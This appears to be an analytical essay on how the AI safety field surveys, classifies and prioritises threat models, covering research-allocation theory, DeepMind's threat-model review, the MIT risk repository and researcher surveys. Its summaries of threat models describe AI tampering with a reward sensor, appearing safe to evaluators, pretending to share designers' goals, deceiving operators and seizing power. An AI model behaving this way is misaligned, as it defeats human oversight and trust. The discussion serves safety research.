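Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having had everyone work on the right theory from the start, and u₂ is the value of settling the dispute after dividing the work. Suppose the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, p is 0.5, and u₂ is half of u₁. Dividing the work is then better, by 0.25 to 0.10. If u₂ is only a tenth of u₁ because the answer arrives late, dividing the work is worse, by 0.05 to 0.10. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a better reason to concentrate on one theory than those who expect it to take decades.

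The case for dividing research effort is stronger for threat models than for the competing theories Kitcher discusses. Only one of two incompatible theories can be true, but AI could make both pandemics and coups more likely. Preventing one would not prevent the other, so the field may need to keep working on several threats even after it learns which is most probable.

### How a whole field can drop the right idea

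The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave another reason to worry about how quickly researchers come to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), a reply to him, describes his models as among the earliest and most influential on how communication affects scientific communities.

In the model Zollman published in 2010, scientists choose between two methods that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. They don't know these rates, and they start with different, randomly chosen beliefs about them. In each round, every scientist applies the method that currently looks better to them 1,000 times. They then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

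Scientists in the model learn about a method only when somebody uses it. A scientist working alone might believe that one method works 25% of the time and another 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. She would use the second method, get the results she expected, and never discover that the first is better.

When one scientist in a group neglects a method, someone else will often be testing it. Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups in which each scientist saw only those of two neighbours. The poorly connected groups found the better method more often. When everyone shares results, a run of unlucky results with the better method reaches the whole group at once, so they all abandon it and produce no new results that could correct the mistake. In a poorly connected group, some scientists don't see the unlucky results in time, so they keep testing the method.

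Stubbornness had a similar effect. Scientists with very strong initial beliefs did best when they shared everything, because no early result could sway them all. Scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this diversity, by widening the search for solutions or slowing their spread.

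Zollman's model assumes that evidence about an option comes from the people who study it, and this is mostly true of AI threats. If nobody measures how much political influence citizens keep as AI spreads, no results will show that gradual disempowerment deserved more attention. However, feedback on AI threats is much poorer than in the model. Zollman's scientists get new results every round, but researchers can't observe AI catastrophes over and over, so a field that dropped the right threat model might take even longer to notice.

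This does not mean that researchers should communicate less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* argues that restricting communication helps only on hard problems, which are where scientists most need each other's data. Delaying communication is a less restrictive way to keep some independence. Four teams of astronomers in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately, using different methods, before comparing their images of a black hole. Researchers could likewise write down their own lists and weights before seeing anyone else's.

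Later research has cast doubt on Zollman's historical example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. In the usual account, this one study led doctors to abandon the correct theory that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. They doubt that the case shows harm from too much communication, and suspect that other historical examples would be hard to find.

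Their version may be more relevant to AI. Earlier studies of bacteria in ulcers had failed to replicate, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, so researchers pursued the cause that doctors could treat. AI developers have a similar reason to concentrate on threats they can test for and block. Ulcer researchers also had a range of ideas, but even a 1950 theory that combined personality, emotional strain, genetic factors and stomach acid left out bacteria.

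Science has also benefited from people who refused to join a consensus. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, and Kitcher thinks it was fortunate that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. A shared portfolio could make such dissent harder if funders treated it as a list of the only respectable topics. Laws, tests and job descriptions based on the list would then give many people a reason to defend it. Such lists can change, as OpenAI's did when new legal requirements covered manipulation, but legal requirements wouldn't help add a threat that no regulator has heard of.

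### When a few experts know more

An opponent could accept all of this and still object that a small group of specialists may know more than everyone else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that researchers in general do not share the specialists' concern with extinction. If most of them have never examined the arguments closely, averaging in their views could make the field's priorities worse.

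The objection depends on how much better the specialists are and how similar the outsiders' mistakes are. If a specialist group's typical error is half the size of an outside group's, the average of ten outside groups beats the specialists only when the correlation between the outsiders' errors is below about 0.17. The correlation would probably be higher than that if the outsiders had all read the same few reports. Combining both sets of estimates, with extra weight on the specialists', would usually do better than using either alone, as long as the two did not make the same mistakes.

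Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, expect diverse groups to make better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a less varied group whose members are individually better. They also cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that inclusive democracies should, on average, choose better than a wise few. In Hong and Page's model, however, everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody proposes it, whereas people comparing AI takeover with gradual disempowerment have no such way to tell which answer is better.

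Specialists can't test their overall rankings against outcomes either, which weakens the case for deferring to them. A biologist who studies uplift can run an experiment and find out that she was wrong, but nobody can check a forecast of AI takeover against past takeovers, because there have been none. Deference to specialists therefore makes more sense for individual steps in a threat model, such as whether a novice could grow a pathogen with AI help, than for the overall ranking. Cremer and Kemp suggest that speculative threats can rank higher because people can tell seemingly complete stories about them that nobody can yet rule out.

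### Agreeing on coverage without agreeing on weights

Researchers might avoid much of this dispute by agreeing only on which threats somebody must study. Each group would still work on the threats it thought most important, while funders made sure that every threat on the list had some support.

The budget example gives a rough measure of what that would achieve. Suppose the group with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 controls the money but accepts that every threat must receive at least 10%. It would choose a budget of 80%, 10% and 10%. If the group's weights are right, this budget loses about 2% of the attainable benefit. If equal weights are right, it loses 12%, compared with 21% without the rule. The rule therefore provides about two thirds of the protection that averaging would, without requiring the group to change its mind.

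A minimum share also creates problems. Someone has to decide what counts as one threat. If a list divided takeover into sudden, gradual and accidental versions, each would get 10%, and a list with ten entries would use up the budget. The minimum might also be too small to achieve anything. Ten per cent of a large fund could support a serious team, but the same share of a small fund might pay for only one researcher, who, under Kitcher's model, would accomplish little alone.

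A shared portfolio also needs researchers who are willing to work on threats they consider minor. Kitcher considered whether scientists could all believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursued the other. He pointed out that a scientist who cares only about finding the truth herself has no reason to volunteer. Volunteering becomes reasonable once she wants the community to succeed and considers what her colleagues are already doing. Many people in AI safety say they want this kind of shared success, and the usual advice to look for neglected problems appeals to that wish. Even so, a young researcher takes a career risk by spending three years on a threat that her senior colleagues rank last, so funders might need to offer such projects longer grants.

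A portfolio that covers every threat on a list can still miss threats that nobody has listed, just as the 1950 theory of ulcers left out bacteria. A funder could reserve part of the budget for proposals that fit no existing category and choose among the plausible ones by lottery, which would reduce the influence of reviewers' shared assumptions. Many of those projects would probably lead nowhere, but they would be worth funding if an occasional one revealed a threat that the whole field had missed.

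Researchers could agree on coverage, with a minimum for each listed threat and a reserve for unlisted ones. This would avoid most of the problems Kitcher and Zollman describe, but supporters would lose part of what they wanted, because policymakers would still hear researchers disagree about which threat matters most.

### Who should set the weights

The weights also depend on how bad each outcome would be. Cremer and Kemp think the field's standard definitions hide this judgement, because they refer to humanity's long-term potential and people disagree about what that is. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. Many people would reject that comparison. The vagueness also affects public debate, since journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate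 of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes could happen from the ethics of which futures are worth protecting. Recommendations for reducing risk would then go to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would discuss them and vote. Cremer and Kemp think everyone should have a say in which risks to run, because everyone would bear the consequences of a mistake.

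A recent expert study described by MIT Sloan found the same mismatch between power and exposure. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and governance bodies, but expected users and the public, who have little power to prevent the harm, to suffer most of it.

Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as protection against dangerous attempts to prevent catastrophe. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and fear of extinction could justify extreme measures. They discuss Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. They think citizens would be unlikely to accept such plans, or to tolerate a risk that could kill many of them. This safeguard should work best against sudden disasters that voters can picture. It may be weaker against gradual disempowerment, where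 each step could bring cheaper goods or better services and voters might not see the harm clearly until they had lost much of their influence.

If the public set every weight, they would also have to judge technical questions, such as how far another million dollars would reduce the risk of a cyberattack. It would be more workable to leave those estimates to specialists and let citizens decide how much worse extinction is than a permanent dictatorship, or how much freedom to give up for safety. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have handled comparably difficult material and recommended extensive policy changes. An assembly on AI would still depend on its witnesses, and if they all came from the same few research groups, it would probably overlook the same things those groups do. The organisers would need to invite people who hold rival threat models and let them question one another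 in front of the members.

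## Reviews and classifications of published threat models

Someone has to find out which threat models exist before funders can spread effort across them or an assembly can hear from people who hold rival ones. Several teams have tried, some by collecting detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and others by collecting the categories people use for AI risks. The second approach covers far more risks but explains much less about how any of them would happen.

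### DeepMind's review

In November 2022, the artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) reviewed ten well-known threat models. The team considered only accounts in which misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its designers did not intend, leads to existential catastrophe and the main cause is technical. It excluded catastrophes that result from people's decisions about how to use AI, such as misuse, coups and war between states.

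*Threat Model Literature Review* sorts the ten accounts by technical cause and by the route from that cause to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which the feedback during training rewards the wrong behaviour. The team counts feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. In an example from a paper by Cohen and colleagues, an AI earns rewards for keeping a room at a set temperature, but the reward depends on a sensor's reading. A capable enough AI could discover this by experiment and tamper with the sensor.

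The other cause is goal misgeneralisation. The feedback in training may have been good, but in new situations the system pursues a goal nobody intended. It must pursue that goal competently rather than simply break down. Nate Soares of MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though people did not make that their goal when they came to understand it.

Either cause can lead to catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking, in which a system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, including a wrong one. The harm can also come from complicated interactions among many AI systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

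Carlsmith's argument and Christiano's two scenarios were among the ten accounts, as was the paper by Cohen and colleagues. The other six were:

- Ajeya Cotra describes a company that trains a model on human feedback while racing its rivals and taking only obvious precautions. The model learns to look safe to its evaluators, comes to understand that it is in training, and takes power once human control slips.
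- Richard Ngo tells a similar story in three phases of training. He argues that a habit of gaining resources would carry over to new situations better than honesty or obedience.
- Rohin Shah, a member of the team, treats training as a search through possible programs. The search favours programs that choose plans by their consequences, and for many goals the best plan starts with acquiring resources.
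- Soares expects an AI's abilities to extend suddenly to many fields, while the techniques that kept its goals in check stop working.
- Evan Hubinger argues that training can more easily produce a model that pretends to share its designers' goal than one that really shares it.
- Andrew Critch describes companies that automate one job after another because competition punishes those that don't. Eventually automated firms use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to survive. The outcome is the same whichever firm starts.

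| Technical cause | Misaligned power-seeking | Interaction of many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and colleagues | Critch; Christiano's "whimper" |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Soares; Hubinger | None |
| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano's "bang"; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | None |

Five of the ten accounts fall in one cell, and eight end in misaligned power-seeking. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. It also noted that two cells were empty, and that none of the accounts it reviewed had goal misgeneralisation leading to catastrophe through many interacting systems. The review found possible duplicates, since Cotra's account might already cover Ngo's, and Carlsmith's includes many of the others.

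Some of these placements could easily have been different. Under the team's definition, a single badly rewarded training example makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that example had no effect. Any large training set probably contains one, so strictly speaking very few failures would involve goal misgeneralisation alone. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined AI seeking power in his "whimper" scenario, but the team analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that made it most different from the other accounts. If the team had included power-seeking, Critch's account might have been alone in its column.

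A grid like this can reveal only missing combinations of its own categories. Someone looking for empty cells in 2022 would not have found gradual disempowerment. It would fit the column for interacting systems, but neither technical cause describes it well, because it starts with economies and states no longer needing people's work.

### The threat model the team agreed on

The team then looked for an account that all its members found plausible. They asked which threat model would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), a collection of the team's posts, lists eight authors for the answer.

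Their threat model combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and was closest to Cotra's account. In this model, developers would need few further fundamental innovations to build AGI. Training would produce a system that chooses plans by their consequences, has a goal its designers did not intend, and seeks power to achieve it. The system would deceive its operators about this.

The question assumed that the catastrophe had happened, so the members did not need to agree on how likely it was. A member who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 50% could have endorsed the same account. The members still differed on some details. More broadly, the team thought researchers disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it.

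A reader challenged the part about deception, arguing that training on human feedback already rewards an AI for misleading people because evaluators approve of whatever looks good to them. The reader concluded that Christiano's "whimper" needs fewer assumptions than a story about an AI that schemes for power, and should be considered more likely.

One author, speaking only personally, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is that doom happens, which is not useful. In this author's view, a detail is worth adding if scenarios that include it make up much of the probability of catastrophe and it suggests a remedy. The author put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. If the AI knows that it is acting against its designers' wishes, researchers can try to extract that knowledge.

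The reader answered that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. An AI might acquire misleading habits in the same way, in which case a search for thoughts about deception would find nothing. This crux is useful because it affects which research to do. If the author is right, tools that read an AI's reasoning could catch the problem, but if the reader is right, researchers would need to look for something more general. In a later comment, a member of the team still endorsed the agreed threat model but was unsure how likely this kind of deception was to arise in large language models.

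Agreement among eight colleagues is weak evidence that their account is correct. They worked for the same company on the same kind of AI, they chose which literature to review, and one of them had written one of the ten accounts. People who think misaligned AI is a minor problem rarely join a team like this. The team's agreement would be more convincing if a second team with a different background had reached the same conclusion without seeing the first team's answer.

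The exercise is a better model for how to reach agreement. The team used shared definitions and a question that excluded likelihood. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah had proposed a further rule of dividing a threat model into a development model (how people build AGI) and a risk model (how it then causes a catastrophe). Two researchers can then find out which of the two they disagree about. Carlsmith's argument, for example, has only a risk model.

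### A repository of 1,725 risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger, with 1,725 risks, from biased hiring to extinction, taken from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* that they built it because researchers, companies and policymakers often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem.

The first edition, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The team registered its plan in advance and searched one academic database and seven collections of preprints. To save time, it used software that learns from the screeners' decisions and moves promising papers up the queue. The team already knew of four important papers, and the software placed one of them several thousand places down. A different model found it almost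 immediately. The team could catch this mistake only because it knew of the paper, so a review could miss unfamiliar papers in the same way without anyone noticing.

The team wanted broad classifications, so after registering its plan it added a rule excluding documents about a single category of risk. This rule would normally exclude a paper that develops one threat model in depth, and that threat model would enter the database only as a heading in someone else's classification.

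The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts its entries in two ways. A causal taxonomy records whether people or AI cause the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether the risk occurs before or after an AI system's release. A domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides these domains into 24 subdomains, one more than in the first edition. The new subdomain covers risks from interactions between AI agents.

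A risk that fits several domains counts in only one, so the domains' shares of the database add up to 100%, apart from rounding. This prevents double counting, but some subdomains overlap so much that the choice between them is partly arbitrary. For example, an AI that deceives its developers to seize power could fit two subdomains. The definition of the one on AI pursuing its own goals mentions deception, and the definition of the one on dangerous capabilities mentions both deception and misaligned AI. A reader who looks only in the subdomain the coders didn't choose will miss the entry.

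The headings also divide threats differently than AI companies' policies do. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share a subdomain, although most companies track them separately. Gradual disempowerment has no subdomain of its own, and parts of it fall under loss of human agency, concentration of power and the devaluation of human effort. Anyone counting papers on it would have to search all three and decide which entries describe it.

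The database's 1,725 entries are not all distinct dangers. The team recorded risks as they were presented in the original frameworks, so a danger listed in several frameworks appears several times. The number of entries also depends on how finely each framework divides its risks: one with 40 narrow headings contributes 40 entries, compared with five for one with five broad headings.

The repository works well as a common index. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers used taxonomies of risks and other features to map more than 1,000 governance documents. Such a comparison can show which risks researchers discuss but lawmakers have not addressed. However, the index does not rank the risks. When the first edition came out, VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* quoted the head of the laboratory, Neil Thompson,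 as saying that better information on experts' main concerns would follow the next phase of research. Saeri, Graham and colleagues later examined those concerns in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### "Solving the Right Problem"

The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech (the group behind the repository) and the Future of Life Institute are partners in the project closest to a full review of existential threat models. Their "Solving the Right Problem" asks which threat models of existential risk from AI have been published, and which frameworks and categories are used to classify them.

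The team registered its protocol in advance. This makes it harder to quietly drop threat models that the organisers find implausible, which is a useful protection because one partner campaigns on AI risk. A document qualifies if it proposes or substantially develops a threat model, including its causal mechanisms and pathways, or a way of classifying such models. The team excludes three kinds of document:

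- work on other risks, such as bias or privacy, with no connection to an existential outcome;
- work that only cites existing threat models;
- work on countermeasures that takes a threat model for granted.

These rules suit a catalogue of mechanisms much better than the repository's do, because a paper about one threat model can qualify. But they would exclude a paper on an AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions of people unless it connected the pandemic to an existential outcome. They also exclude papers that only propose countermeasures, so the review will show which threats researchers have described, but not which ones they spend their time on.

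The team took its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where many safety researchers publish. It then asked experts to suggest missing documents, including book chapters and blog posts, as long as each had an identifiable author and a stable address. Experts check the current list before submitting a document, and the team applies the full criteria.

If the experts wrote their own lists before seeing the search results, the team could also estimate how many threat models both the search and the experts had missed. Suppose the search found 40 threat models and the experts named 30, of which 20 were among the 40. The search would have found two thirds of the experts' models. If it found the same share of all published models, there would be 60 in total (40 divided by two thirds). The two lists together contain 50, so about ten would still be missing. The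 real number would probably be higher, because well-known models are more likely to appear on both lists. The team cannot make this estimate under the current procedure, because experts submit only what the search missed.

In May 2026 the review was still under way, and the team had not fully examined the candidate documents on the list. The project does not appear to have published any findings since, so nobody can yet cite it for a complete list or a consensus.

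The review is the first stage of a multi-paper project. The Existential Risk Observatory plans to examine the cruxes behind each threat model next, and then address its questions about alignment, governance, and the balance between attackers and defenders. The work on cruxes will probably be the hardest part, because a literature review can establish that Soares expects alignment techniques to fail suddenly and that Christiano expects a slower decline, but not which of them is right.

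### Describing a risk by its dimensions

Chin suggests describing each risk by answering seven questions about it instead of placing it under one heading. The table shows this method applied to gradual loss of control, Chin's term for the slow build-up of dependence on AI, with gradual disempowerment as the main scenario.

| Dimension | Question | Answer for gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
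| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do? | Varies, or succeeds |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? | Varies |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Several |
| Linearity | Is the path to harm direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Feedback and cascades |
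| Reach | Does the harm stay mainly with those involved, or spread to others? | Stays with those involved |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Varies, or direct |

Each answer suggests possible countermeasures. Screening customers for bad motives would not help against gradual loss of control, because nobody intends it. Many interacting agents are involved, so Chin recommends mapping how they interact. Small failures can cascade, so Chin also recommends methods that check the whole system for hazards as well as its separate parts.

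Chin's historical comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large sale of financial contracts, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market in minutes. Traders had automated the market over years, so the crash supports the claim that gradual automation can end in a sudden failure. It is weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because the market recovered within half an hour.

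Two rows of the table have two answers because Chin gives both. Chin describes competency and order as variable when discussing the risk, but in the summary describes the AI as competent and the effect as direct. If one author can classify the same risk in two ways, different researchers will probably disagree more often. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. A simple test would be to give several people the same threat descriptions and measure how often their answers match.

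The answers on reach are also questionable. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as harming mainly those involved, but most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with the attack. Gradual loss of control gets the same classification, but it could impoverish people who never chose to use AI.

Risks with similar dimensions can also need different remedies. Chin treats state surveillance with AI as similar to biological weapons, since both involve people misusing a capable system. But customer screening, which might hinder a terrorist, would not stop a government with its own system. The dimensions are therefore better for suggesting questions about a threat than for choosing a response. To choose a response, a planner needs to know the steps that lead to the harm, which Chin sets out in a separate pathway model for each risk.

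### Why the number of papers does not measure likelihood

The most common threat in a review is not necessarily the most likely one. In the first edition of the MIT repository, 63% of documents mentioned unfair discrimination, 46% mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, and 12% mentioned competitive races to develop AI. Discrimination is easier to study than a race between states, because researchers can measure it in existing systems. Authors also copy headings from one another, so a threat that appeared in an influential early framework will keep appearing in later ones.

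*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk in the academic literature. It lists them alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time, and it does not assess how plausible they are.

If other evidence suggests that a threat is serious, a low count can be a reason to give the threat more attention, because it is neglected. A funder therefore can't use the count without a separate estimate of the threat's likelihood.

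The quality of the papers matters too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the debate was fragmented and its bold claims often lacked support. An earlier review, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, found few peer-reviewed articles, little risk modelling and no standard terminology. Philosophical discussion was by far the most common method, and papers that repeat the same philosophical argument add little evidence to the original.

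Reviewers could record which argument each paper depends on and count the arguments instead of the papers. They would need to look beyond academic journals. Christiano, Soares and Critch published their accounts as online posts, so a review limited to peer-reviewed work would find only papers that cite them.

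## Surveys and a Delphi study of researchers

A literature review can show which threat models researchers have published, but not how many people believe each one. Surveys give some idea of that, although the results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded.

### Five scenarios in 2020

In August 2020, a small team sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The team asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the scenarios that might have led to it. There were five scenarios, plus "other":

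- one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*;
- society loses its direction by pursuing whatever AI can measure, as in Christiano's "whimper";
- many influence-seeking AI systems take control, as in Christiano's "bang";
- developments in AI worsen a war between people, and the war causes the catastrophe;
- someone deliberately misuses AI outside a war.

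The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Most researchers did not think the five were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two. Each scenario was also given 70% or more by at least one respondent. These high answers raised the means to between 15% and 18%, but had little effect on the medians.

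The team measured the spread of opinion by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between people's answers and the centre of the group. For comparison, imagine six camps of equal size, each certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the people answer 100% and the rest answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The believers are 83.3 points from the mean and everyone else is 16.7 points from it. The average distance is therefore

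(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points.

The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, roughly a third to two thirds of the 28 points that six polarised camps would produce. Researchers had not split into camps, but they were far from agreement. The benchmark of 28 applies only to distances from the mean. The six camps would score 16.7 if distances were measured from the median, which would be 0%.

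Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Many may therefore have been open to changing their minds, so the disagreement seems less entrenched than the spread of answers alone suggests.

"Other" had the highest median of the six options. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of these had no public write-up at the time. A funder relying on published threat models would have missed most of them, which supports keeping part of a budget for unlisted threats.

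The team defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, very capable AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The team had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might have read the question more narrowly and that the instructions should have been clearer.

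These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and most of the published work on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Still, the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

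### Familiarity and concern

The 2020 survey covered people who already worked on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group to find out why some AI experts worry about catastrophe and others don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, and 9% worked on AI safety.

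Many respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

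People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The gap was wider on the more specific question of whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that they can, compared with 41% of the others.

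Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same correlation. An experiment within the survey offers a weak test. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and answered the same questions before and after. Their answers barely changed. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and reading one short text gives people much less knowledge than being familiar with the field.

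The survey also found two clusters of belief: some people see AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. This difference matters for threat models because someone who sees AI as a tool can dismiss AI takeover and still take coups or engineered pandemics seriously.

Some of the apparent scepticism may therefore concern one threat model. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). One respondent said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow harm to society. Field did not ask people to compare threats,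 so the survey can't show how common that view is.

The comparison between professions is much less reliable. Each of the nine average scores for safety researchers matches a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the scores come from only seven people.

### What safety leaders would fund

A February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, came closer to the question of priorities. Of the respondents, 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

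Part of that range probably reflects different ideas of disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said would not necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to successors that share many of their values.

The organisers then asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to several risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy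 and policy ranked near the top.

The question concerned the next unit of effort, and the field already devotes a lot of effort to misaligned AI, so the low score for this threat does not mean that these leaders thought it unlikely or unimportant. Some respondents chose based on where more effort was needed. One wanted the community to focus less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas those agencies might contribute to an authoritarian state.

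Opinions about misaligned AI also varied with when people expected artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while the others leaned clearly towards less. Timelines may therefore be a crux in the disagreement over priorities, although a survey can't show whether changing someone's timeline would change their priorities.

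A critic objected that the organisers had sampled one cluster of the field and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, circulated memos that recommended work on human takeovers, and then polled them. The critic guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk.

An organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Another participant in the discussion listed five groups with different views, including MIRI, supporters of a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

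The objection is a good reason not to treat +0.78 as the field's opinion. It weakens the evidence for the split over timelines less, because the same organisers invited the people on both sides. The critic also suspected that some respondents had asked for more of everything. If so, the slightly negative score for misaligned AI is more striking, because respondents could have supported extra work on it without giving anything up.

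### How the question shapes the answer

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and half of them answered 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to how the group framed its questions.

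Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without an explanation of how it might happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should include the question.

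Asking researchers about extinction is a reasonable way to find out how likely they think it is, but it can't show whether they would have raised the subject themselves. Van Erven's objection matters most for threat models, because researchers who give the same probability may have different catastrophes in mind.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers and kept 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey; 5.3% finished it.

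O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with some answers in more than one. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and that debate has given existential risk too much prominence.

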